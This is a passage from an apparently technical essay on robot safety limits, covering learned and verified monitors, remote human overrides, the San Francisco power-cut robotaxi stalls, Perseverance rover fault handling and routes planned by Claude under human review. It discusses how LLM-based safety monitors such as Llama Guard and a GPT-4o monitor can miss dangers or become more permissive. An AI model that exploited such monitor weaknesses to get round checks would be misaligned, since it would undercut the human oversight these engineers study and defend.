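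A learned monitor may also fail together with the controller. RoboGuard's developers used GPT-4o for both the planner and the monitor. The monitor does not see the user's prompt, which protects it from manipulation, but the planner and the monitor may both miss a danger that GPT-4o does not recognise.

Monitors can also be too slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the delay from a monitor's diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent. In the household comparison, RoboGuard's checks took 7.6 seconds per task. That may be acceptable before the robot sets off, but a rover moving at 1.5 m/s would travel more than 11 m in that time.

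### Monitors that can only add caution

A possible compromise is to let a learned monitor forbid actions but never permit one that the verified monitor has rejected. Wan and colleagues show that this preserves the guarantee, because removing actions from a set that the verified monitor has certified as safe cannot make the set unsafe. Skipping the certification whenever a learned component reports high confidence would destroy the guarantee, because a faulty component could report high confidence every time.

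The household comparison shows what the extra caution can cost.

| Monitor | Unsafe requests that ended in harm | Safe requests blocked | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | none | none |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules | 36% | 3% | almost none |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction | 20% | 3% | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction and a camera image | 29% | 2% | under 1 s |
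| RoboSafe, with checks written by a language model | 6% | 91% | 23 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a monitor. Giving Llama Guard a camera image made it less protective. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects dominate the image and make the request seem harmless. If so, extra information can make a learned monitor more permissive, and engineers have to limit its authority through how they connect it to the robot.

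Forbidding an action can also be unsafe. If a learned monitor stops a delivery robot halfway across a road, it creates the danger described earlier. The monitor's alarms should therefore trigger a verified fallback that suits the robot's current situation, and the robot should check the monitor's output before leaving the kerb.

The compromise fails if the verified monitor depends on learned perception, because the robot is then allowed to drive whenever a camera network reports an empty path. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) suggest a fallback controller that uses only reliable sensors. The monitor could likewise treat everything the sonar detects as an obstacle, regardless of the camera network's output. The network could add obstacles or lower the speed limit near children, but not remove any obstacle. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components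 report "unknown" instead of guessing, and the monitor can then slow the robot.

A verified filter can also enforce a limit that a learned model has identified. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Brunke and colleagues used barrier filters in this way for rules that depend on the meaning of a scene. For example, if a network recognises a laptop, the filter could keep a cup of water out of the space above it. Even if the filter's calculation is sound, the laptop is unprotected if the network does not recognise it.

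The same is true of the knife. If only a learned monitor can recognise a child, the robot will hand the knife to any child that monitor misses, and the verified monitor will not stop it. Making the learned monitor stricter will also make the robot refuse more adults. If even a few misses are unacceptable, it is probably better to replace the rule with one that needs no recognition, such as keeping the knives in a drawer the robot cannot open.

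## Giving people the power to stop or take over

People recognise many dangers that a robot's monitor misses, so a person can also stop or take control of most robots. How much this helps depends on how quickly the person can act and whether the robot stays safe until then.

### Four kinds of override

| Override | What the robot needs | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button on the robot | A circuit that stops the motors without help from the main software | A second or two for somebody within reach | Nobody is within reach |
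| Wireless stop | A receiver that can trigger the stop by itself | About the same, plus a fraction of a second for the radio | The handset is out of range, has a flat battery or belongs to another robot |
| Remote driver | Live video and a low speed limit | Reaction time and network lag on every correction | The video freezes or arrives late |
| Remote helper who answers questions | The ability to notice that it needs help, and a safe way to wait | Seconds, or many minutes when helpers are busy | The helper gives a wrong answer, or the robot never asks |

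A stop button on the robot is the simplest stop control to verify, but a person walking at 1.5 m/s can't catch up with a robot driving away at the same speed. A wireless stop solves that problem but adds a radio link. If the handset transmits only when somebody presses the button, a flat battery goes unnoticed until somebody needs to stop the robot. A safer handset sends a constant "may move" signal that the button interrupts, so a flat battery also stops the robot.

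Most companies with driverless vehicles avoid remote driving. In reply to questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies, Aurora (2026) wrote that its trucks accept advice from remote staff but no steering, braking or accelerator commands. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car will not exceed 10 mph under their control.

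A remote helper does not drive the vehicle, but a wrong answer can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. It sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. All the companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office writes that this case casts doubt on that claim. When a wrong answer could injure somebody, a car could require the same answer from two people before it moves.

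### How far the robot travels first

Suppose human reaction and network lag together take 2 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 3 m in that time. With the rover brakes from the earlier calculation, it travels another 0.3 m before the brakes respond and 1.1 m while slowing down, for a total of 4.4 m. With an automatic monitor, the stopping distance at the same steady speed was less than 1.7 m.

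Human reaction accounts for most of the 2 seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The round-trip difference is 0.2 seconds, in which the robot moves 30 cm and a car at 30 mph moves 2.7 m. A median does not show how slow the slowest messages are, and some messages in the drone flights described earlier took nearly 3 seconds. Gill-Lakhowal advises factories to document how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors.

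Without braking, the robot would cover those 4.4 m in about 3 seconds. A person can therefore prevent it from hitting a stationary obstacle only if they are already watching and the danger is visible at least 3 seconds ahead. In a Santa Monica collision that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. At that speed, the car would have covered 15 m in 2 seconds. The remote helper acted after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

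People can handle dangers that develop over many seconds or that take judgement to recognise, such as a crowd gathering around a delivery robot, smoke coming from its battery or a street that police are about to close. Preventing collisions, tipping over and excessive force needs an automatic monitor. A helper who only answers the robot's questions can handle even fewer dangers than someone watching it, because the robot must first detect that something is unusual.

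### When contact is lost

A robot that relies on a person must detect when that person can no longer reach it. The operator's station usually sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated at a fixed interval. Each heartbeat resets a watchdog timer on the robot, and if the timer runs out, the robot starts its fallback. The program that handles the operator's commands should send the heartbeat, because if the radio sends it independently, it will continue after that program has crashed.

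Engineers have to choose how long the timer runs. The table assumes a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and ten heartbeats a second, one in ten of which is lost at random.

| Timeout | Heartbeats missed in a row | Needless stops | Distance travelled before the fallback starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 3 | 32 an hour | 0.45 m |
| 0.6 s | 6 | One in 31 hours | 0.9 m |
| 1 s | 10 | One in 35 years | 1.5 m |

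A timeout of one second looks best here, but real losses come in bursts, for instance when a robot drives behind steel shelving, so engineers should measure how long the gaps last at the site. If the robot has its own collision monitor, the timeout can be longer, because the operator is then needed only for slower dangers.

A vehicle's fallback after losing contact must suit its surroundings, as with any other fault. Motional, which develops robotaxis, wrote to the senator that its cars move to or keep a safe position and come to a controlled stop. If an Aurora truck requests help and gets no response, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

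Spacecraft have a much slower version, the command-loss timer, which restarts with every command from Earth. If it runs out, the spacecraft treats its receiver as failed and may switch to a spare or enter safe mode. The timeout is typically days, because controllers may have no reason to send anything for a while. It should be long enough that a quiet week doesn't trigger it, but short enough that a spacecraft with a dead receiver doesn't wait days longer than necessary to try the spare.

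In April 1978, a timer on Voyager 2 first reacted to a fault that did not exist, then probably saved the mission. Controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week, so the timer ran out and switched the spacecraft to its backup receiver. The backup had a fault that let it pick up only a very narrow band of frequencies. The spacecraft later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. A week later the timer ran out again and restored the backup. Controllers have used it ever since, adjusting their transmission frequency to match.

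### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

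The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car.

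*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

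Remote help fails in this way when its staffing is based on average demand. Suppose 20 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each of 800 cars asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. Then a power cut makes each car ask after every 10 minutes of driving, which would produce 80 requests a minute if all the cars kept moving. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once half the fleet is standing still. The 400 cars still moving then send 40 requests a minute, as many as the helpers can answer, and each of the other 400 waits for 10 minutes.

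In this example, either doubling the number of helpers or halving the number of requests would almost clear the queue. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for help less often, and a sudden rise in questions about dead signals triggers an alert. This removes some human checks when the streets are most confusing. It is probably still an improvement, because the rule for a dark signal is simple and a ten-minute wait in an intersection is also dangerous.

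More staff might not have been enough. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach a helper. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to work out which to move first. That is difficult if helpers deal with each car separately.

### More stoppages and new rules in 2026

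On 31 March 2026, many robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). The doors opened, but according to GDN Online some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Passengers in a car that stops in its lane may therefore be unsafe whether they stay inside or get out.

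Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars stuck in holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July ran out of battery and blocked traffic further. A car should leave or park before its charge runs low.

China stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan stoppage, and regulators told local governments to conduct reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since resumed issuing them.

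Rules that California adopted on 28 April require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The rules set training and licensing standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

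These rules set a time limit for answering the emergency services, but a car waiting at a dark signal also needs a prompt answer. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure they have a backup. A bill before the California Legislature, SB 1246, would require at least one remote assistant for every three robotaxis in one version and for every five in another. Waymo told Senator Markey in February that it had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. With the whole fleet on the road, the bill would require 600 to 1,000 assistants, depending on the version.

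Officials at the scene can direct a driverless car only if it can interpret their instructions. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways, mainly because the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that another reason for the ban was an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that days after the ban the company recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand.

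### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 25% after that.

Reliable automation makes the problem worse. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when the gauges were their only task. An operator who catches a third of a robot's failures can prevent at most a third of its accidents. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at her phone and did not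 prevent the crash.

One option is to give each operator fewer robots. If an operator looks at each robot's video for 5 seconds in turn, each of ten robots goes unwatched for 45 seconds, in which it can travel 68 m. With three robots, each goes unwatched for 10 seconds and can travel 15 m. But an operator with fewer robots also has fewer events to respond to and gets more bored. The Uber operator looked away from the road despite having only one car to watch.

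Drills address the boredom. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, an operator on seven-hour shifts will see one about every 140 shifts. Staging a fault in every shift keeps the task familiar and makes it possible to measure how many faults the operator catches. Airport X-ray software does this by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The robotaxi companies describe related training. May Mobility, for example, turns helpers' past mistakes into simulations.

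May Mobility's helpers take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The performance of Mackworth's volunteers declined within an hour, but they were watching a clock, which is less stimulating than the helpers' job of answering questions.

Waymo avoids the vigilance problem by having its helpers respond only when a car contacts them. But then nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake without registering uncertainty, as in the Cruise accident, where remote staff connected only after the taxi had begun to pull over. It is therefore best to treat the operator as an addition to the monitor, and to design the robot so that it can stay safely out of the way for longer than the longest wait for an operator.

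### Restarting a stopped robot

Anybody nearby should be able to stop a robot, but only a few people should be able to restart it. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, whereas a mistaken restart can injure somebody kneeling beside the robot to free a wheel.

Emergency stop buttons stay down after somebody presses them. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to do so. A robot that stops because it lost its connection should also wait for a separate command before moving again. If it drove off as soon as the connection returned, a technician who had walked up to it would get no warning. Maintenance workers often put their own padlocks on a machine's power switch, so that nobody can turn it on until every worker has removed theirs.

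Under a strict rule, every car that briefly lost contact would need a visit before restarting, so a one-minute network fault that stopped a whole fleet could block a city for hours. The authority to restart could instead depend on why the robot stopped.

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart it |
|---|---|
| Brief loss of contact, with no other fault | A remote operator, after checking all the cameras |
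| Somebody pressed the stop button | A person at the robot, after finding out why |
| Collision or bumper contact | A person at the robot, after looking around and underneath it |
| Fault in the monitor, brakes or a sensor | A technician, after repairing and testing it |

A remote operator should not restart a robot if part of its surroundings is out of view. After a large stoppage, the robots should restart in small groups, or they may all request help again at once. Waymo had its cars park during the power cut and returned them to their depots in waves.

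Someone at the scene may also need to move a robot that cannot restart. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stalled robotaxi with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control so that the firefighters can drive it away. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials said this work was not the city's job, and SFCTA reports that Waymo agreed the companies relied on first responders too much.

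## How limits and faults work on the Perseverance rover

Operators set limits for NASA's Perseverance rover in advance, and the rover enforces them itself, because nobody on Earth can stop it in time to prevent a collision. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, so a picture of a hazard takes about 12 minutes to arrive, and a stop command takes another 12 to return. At its top speed of 4.2 cm/s, the rover would travel about 60 m in those 24 minutes. It also usually has to stand still to communicate, so operators learn how a drive went only after it has ended.

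Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. On 11 October 2026 it broke the record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026), with a total of 45.22 km (collectSPACE, *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world*, 2026). The engineers who run the rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have published detailed accounts of its limits and faults. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, is the main one and covers driving up to sol 1265, in September 2024. A sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day.

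### From a map on Earth to a stop on Mars

| Layer | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Zones drawn by people | Keep the rover inside some areas and out of others | Images from orbit and from the rover |
| Onboard path planning | Chooses a way around obstacles | Stereo images of the ground ahead |
| Predictive checks | Reject paths on which the rover could tilt too far, scrape its belly or drop a wheel too far | A height map and a forecast of wheel slip |
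| Reactive checks | Stop the rover when a measurement passes a limit | Accelerometers, motor sensors and camera tracking |
| Waiting for Earth | Keeps the rover still until people send a new plan | People's review of the data |

People have to draw the keep-out zones because the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, recognises hazards only by their shape. According to NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*, AutoNav is good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes but does not detect sand. Planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. They also set waypoints for the rover to drive towards, about 120 m apart on long drives.

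Between waypoints, AutoNav looks up to 15 m ahead (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025). *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) explains how AutoNav checks a path. For each of the six wheels, the software draws a box on the height map that covers everywhere the wheel might end up. It then uses the highest and lowest ground in each box to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angle and belly clearance.

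A simplified example with two wheels 2 m apart shows how cautious this is. Suppose the ground is between 20 and 60 cm high in the left wheel's box and between 0 and 10 cm high in the right wheel's box. The tilt could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 degrees. A planner with a limit of 16 degrees rejects the path, although the rover would probably tilt much less. The boxes grow when the software expects more slip, so the planner rejects more paths on slippery ground.

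The rover plans its next move, usually about a metre, while still making the current one, so it has to predict where the current move will end. Just before it starts the next move, it repeats the safety check with a newer estimate of its position. If it finds no acceptable path, the drive ends.

Standing still is a good safe state on Mars because there is no traffic. Perseverance gets its power from decaying plutonium, so unlike Opportunity it does not need sunlight while it waits. On Earth, an analyst checks whether anything went wrong, whether all the wheels are on the ground and whether there are hazards nearby, then gives a "go" or "no-go" for further driving. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) reports only one no-go in a month of fast driving in 2022. The rover lost four sols of driving after a software bug reset its computer mid-drive and put it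 into safe mode.

During that month, planners also extended drives before they had the previous sol's results. On sols 407 to 409, they added waypoints each day without knowing where the rover had stopped, and it covered 699.9 m. The onboard limits had to be good enough to protect the rover until people could review each drive.

### What "90% autonomous" includes

The rover has four drive modes, which differ in how much they check the terrain ahead.

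| Mode | What the rover does | Distance to sol 1265 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID ALL | Steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 22,332 m | 75.1% |
| GUARDED | Stops before a hazard instead of steering around it | 180 m | 0.6% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth without checking the terrain ahead | 7,275 m | 24.5% |
| AVOID KOZ | Steers around keep-out zones but does not check the terrain | 0 m | 0% |

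Verma and her co-authors write that the rover has driven over 90% of its distance autonomously. Their figure includes 4,554 m of UNGUARDED driving, or 15.3% of the total, in which the rover tracked its position with its cameras and mapped the terrain but did not use the map to check whether its path was safe. The AVOID ALL and GUARDED modes, in which the software could keep the rover from driving into a hazard, account for only about 76% of the distance, which brings the total to 91%. collectSPACE therefore overstates AutoNav's role when it reports that AutoNav assessed the terrain ahead for the same 90%.

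That share hardly changed over the next 12 km. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports AVOID ALL at 75.3% and GUARDED at 0.6% by December 2025. People usually plan UNGUARDED driving over ground they can examine in the rover's latest pictures, typically the first 30 m of a drive, so it is not necessarily reckless.

Full hazard avoidance barely slows Perseverance, which averaged 92 m an hour in AVOID ALL mode and 83 in UNGUARDED. Its predecessor, Curiosity, slows from about 103 m an hour to 11 when it both tracks its position by camera and avoids hazards, and its operators have rarely used the two together. Perseverance has a second computer that processes the images while the rover drives. Like F-16 pilots, Perseverance's operators leave the protection on when it rarely interferes.

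### Two limits on tilt

The planner rejects a path if the predicted tilt could exceed the planner's limit. A separate check runs eight times a second and stops the rover if the accelerometers measure a tilt of more than 25 degrees. At top speed, the rover moves only about 5 mm between checks. The engineers have raised the planner's limit twice but have not changed the stopping limit.

| Starting | Planner's limit | Stopping limit | Gap |
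|---|---|---|---|
| At landing | 16° | 25° | 9° |
| Sol 1124 (April 2024) | 20° | 25° | 5° |
| Sol 1246 (August 2024) | 24° | 25° | 1° |

According to Maimone and colleagues, the original 16-degree limit came from the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand dunes, and it was enough for the mostly flat crater floor. In August 2024 Perseverance began to climb towards the crater rim, and its first two uphill drives ended early because the planner found no path within 20 degrees. Before raising the limit to 24 degrees, the team ran thousands of simulated drives over varied terrain, and the rover still drove safely in the simulations.

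Raising the planner's limit is less risky than raising the stopping limit, because if the planner predicts the tilt wrongly, the accelerometers still measure the real tilt without depending on the cameras. However, the two checks are probably not fully independent, because both appear to run on the rover's main computer.

With a gap of only one degree, small errors can cause needless stops. A 5 cm stone missing from the height map adds about 1.4 degrees of tilt on wheels 2 m apart, enough to take a rover tilted at 24 degrees past the 25-degree stopping limit. This should be uncommon, because the planner's figure is a worst case and the real tilt is usually lower. The stopping check can react only after the rover has passed the limit, which may be why the highest tilt reported up to September 2024 was 25.4 degrees, on sol 700.

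### When the planner finds no path

In March 2024, on sol 1096, the rover entered an area with denser rocks and steeper slopes. Several drives ended with a "no path" fault, which means AutoNav found no route within its limits. Engineers generally count these faults as successes rather than malfunctions because the rover has avoided an obstacle. But here they were so frequent that for two months people had to plan the drives themselves, and only as far as they could see that the ground was safe.

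These 35 drives averaged 43 m a sol, compared with 130 m for the mission's 143 autonomous drives. They covered about 1.5 km, which would have taken 12 drives at the autonomous average. Caution accounts for only part of the difference, because most of the autonomous drives were on easier ground and even a better-tuned planner would have needed detours among the rocks.

The team looked for safety margins that the rover did not need. Besides raising the tilt limit, they reduced the required clearance under the belly from 25 to 20 cm, after confirming that the extra 5 cm was unnecessary, and raised a limit on the average current in the drive motors from 1 to 2 amps. These were changes to settings, which the engineers could make fairly quickly. Software changes did not reach the rover until August 2025, and some of the new features stayed switched off even then. The test rover on Earth had lost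 some of its wheel motors to a durability test, so the team could not finish testing the features in time.

Once the planner accepted steeper paths, wheel slip became the next obstacle. Slip is the share of wheel motion that produces no progress. At 60% slip, the limit for autonomous driving at the time, the rover moves only 40 cm for every 1 m its wheels roll. The rover had no more "no path" faults in the weeks after the planner's limit went up to 24 degrees, but excessive slip stopped four of five drives between sols 1251 and 1264.

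The planner used a single table of the slip expected at each tilt, whatever the ground, until the engineers added several others. After the rover has driven on a new type of ground for a while, they compare its measured slip with the tables and choose the one that fits. On firm ground, a table with less slip shrinks the wheel boxes and prevents needless rejections. On loose ground, a table with more slip enlarges the boxes, and the team can then raise the slip limit to as much as 80%. This suits steep slopes with few obstacles, where the rover may slide without hitting anything. The rover still cannot climb some ground. At a site called Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists chose to go elsewhere.

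The team also switched off one check for a single drive. The rover measures its progress by comparing successive camera images, a method called visual odometry. In late 2024, it had to cross 75 m of ground so featureless that this method failed 34 times, and the failures stopped two drives. For the third, on sol 1347, planners disabled the check that stops the rover after repeated failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 m. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have rolled 20 m without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink. The failures continued for the first 26 m, then the ground became more varied and the method worked normally again. Unlike Uber when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking, the team replaced the check with a looser one and had an engineering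 reason for the new limit.

### Position errors that close a corridor

Small errors in visual odometry add up, so the rover becomes less certain where it is on the orbital map. It keeps an estimate of this uncertainty and enlarges every keep-out zone by that distance. If a corridor of width W lies between two keep-out zones and the uncertainty is u, the rover can use only

W − 2u.

A corridor 30 m wide shrinks to 20 m with an uncertainty of 5 m, and closes completely at 15 m.

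This happened on sol 385, when the planned route led between two crater rims that people had marked as keep-out zones. The rover had driven 470 m over three sols without a new position from Earth. The enlarged zones blocked the corridor, so the rover stopped after driving 14 m that sol. The planners had expected this. They used new pictures to work out the rover's position, and it then drove through.

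Since February 2026 the rover has been able to make this correction itself, with a program called Global Localization. Nash, Verma and colleagues describe how it works in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*. The rover takes five pairs of pictures all around it, combines them into a view from above and searches for the best match on an orbital map. In a test on 264 earlier stops, 99% of the results were within 0.93 m of the position human specialists had found.

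On 2 February 2026, after a 159 m drive, the program corrected the rover's position by 1.27 m and reduced the uncertainty in that position from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. A 16 m wide corridor would have been closed to the rover before the correction, but 13 m of its width would have been usable afterward. The program succeeded again on 16 February.

A wrong correction could be more dangerous than a large uncertainty, because the keep-out zones would shrink around the wrong places. The program also runs on a commercial phone chip that originally relayed messages to the Ingenuity helicopter. The chip is much faster than the rover's main computer but has no protection against radiation. The rover therefore runs the program at least twice, and the main computer, which is built to withstand radiation, compares the results. It also rejects corrections that are too large and matches that are too uncertain.

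At first the rover accepted the two answers only if they were identical. In January 2025 they differed by 1 mm, and the rover rejected both. The engineers traced such differences to damaged memory cells. They made the program avoid the cells they had found and raised the permitted difference to 10 cm. On 2 February the first run failed because of a corrupted image, and the next two runs gave identical answers.

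Comparing two runs detects random memory errors, but both runs would make the same mistake if the map were wrong or two places looked alike. The safeguards against those mistakes are the other checks and the program's record on the 264 earlier stops.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) suggests that the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth. That had not been tried when Nash and colleagues wrote. The longest distance without human review was still 699.9 m, set in 2022, and the team was working the program into its daily planning.

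### The stop that wore out the brakes

The rover's response to a jammed wheel could itself damage the steering motors. In August 2023, on sols 896 and 897, wheels that were turning to a new angle pushed against rocks that were mostly buried, and the motors stalled. The second stall led to what the engineers call a hard brake:

1. The wheel jams against the rock, and tension builds up in the mechanism.
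2. The software stops driving the motor and relies on dynamic braking, a passive method that resists rotation but is often too weak to hold a jammed wheel.
3. The motor's brake cannot close yet, because it shares a circuit with the brake of another motor that is still slowing down.
4. The tension turns the jammed motor backwards, and the brake closes while the motor is still turning too fast.

Each hard brake can damage the motor and its brake, so the engineers allow each wheel motor only five during the mission. By sol 1052, the right rear steering motor had made three hard brakes within 156 sols. At that pace, it would have reached the limit in about another 156 sols. The team stopped driving for two weeks to find the cause.

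Curiosity had only three hard-braking events across all its wheel motors in 2,531 sols. Perseverance has 41 brakes to Curiosity's 54 but only half as many brake circuits, so its designers had to pair the wheel motors' brakes. The stall response depended on each brake closing immediately, which the new wiring prevented. Testing a stall in one motor while its partner was still moving would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

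The engineers fixed the problem by changing nine settings. The software now reacts to a high motor current before it detects a stall, and it keeps controlling the motor until the brake has closed. In industrial machine terms, this is closer to a category 1 stop than a category 0 stop. Driving resumed on sol 1066. Several later faults did not cause hard brakes, though they probably would have under the old settings.

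The shared circuits had caused a second problem. On sol 1108, a steering motor turned about 100 degrees after the software had released it, because the brake took longer to close than the software allowed. Engineers found the same behaviour in data from six earlier drives. They measured the brakes' closing times on the test rover and increased the waiting time from 110 to 250 milliseconds.

The hard-brake fix led to needless stops later in 2024, when the steering motors began to show high currents on easy ground. With the new settings, the software no longer tracked a motor's movement after releasing it, so it sometimes drove the motor badly the next time. Extending the tracking to 120 seconds solved the problem. A change to a fallback therefore needs the same testing as the original, including tests of what happens when the robot starts moving again.

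### Two drives planned by a generative model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by an AI model, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The model, Anthropic's Claude, can interpret images as well as text. It received orbital images, slope data and information from years of earlier drives. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built each route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

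The model had no direct access to the rover. JPL ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. Engineers then reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. On Mars, the rover followed the waypoints with its usual onboard protection, and AutoNav could steer it around obstacles between waypoints.

The drives show that a mission can use an unverified model to plan routes without loosening the rover's own limits. The tilt check, for example, works the same way whether a person or a model chose the waypoints. If the model had sent the rover up too steep a slope, the planner should have rejected the path. If the planner had failed to do so, the accelerometer readings should have triggered a stop.

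Engineers changed the model's routes, so it is unclear whether those routes would have been safe without human review. In one case, they adjusted the route through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The ripples were clearer in pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not been given. JPL's summary says the route was made without the input of human route planners, but that is true only of the model's draft.

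Two successful drives are also very little evidence about reliability. Even if 78% of such drives failed, there would be a 5% chance of two successes in a row. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many waypoints the engineers changed, or how the routes compare with those a human planner would have chosen over the same ground.

The engineers estimate that using the model could halve the time they spend on route planning. Skipping the review to save more time would be risky because AutoNav does not detect sand. If the model overlooked a patch of soft sand and nobody marked it as a keep-out zone, the slip limit would stop the rover only after its wheels were in the sand.

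## Arguing that the enforced robot is safe enough

NASA can decide for itself whether Perseverance's limits are good enough, because a mistake would harm only the rover. A company whose robots work among other people usually has to convince someone else, such as a regulator or customer. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

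A safety argument needs a target failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain aviation's target of one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each of those 100 failures can occur at most once in a billion hours to keep the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime to no more than one.

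A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, each working 2,000 hours a year for five years, also accumulates 10 million hours. If there are ten ways for a robot to injure someone seriously, and the target is at most one expected serious injury over the fleet's life, each may occur at most once in 100 million hours. Whether one serious injury is acceptable is a question for the public as well as for the company.

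### Five claims

For a robot with a monitor, the case rests on five claims.

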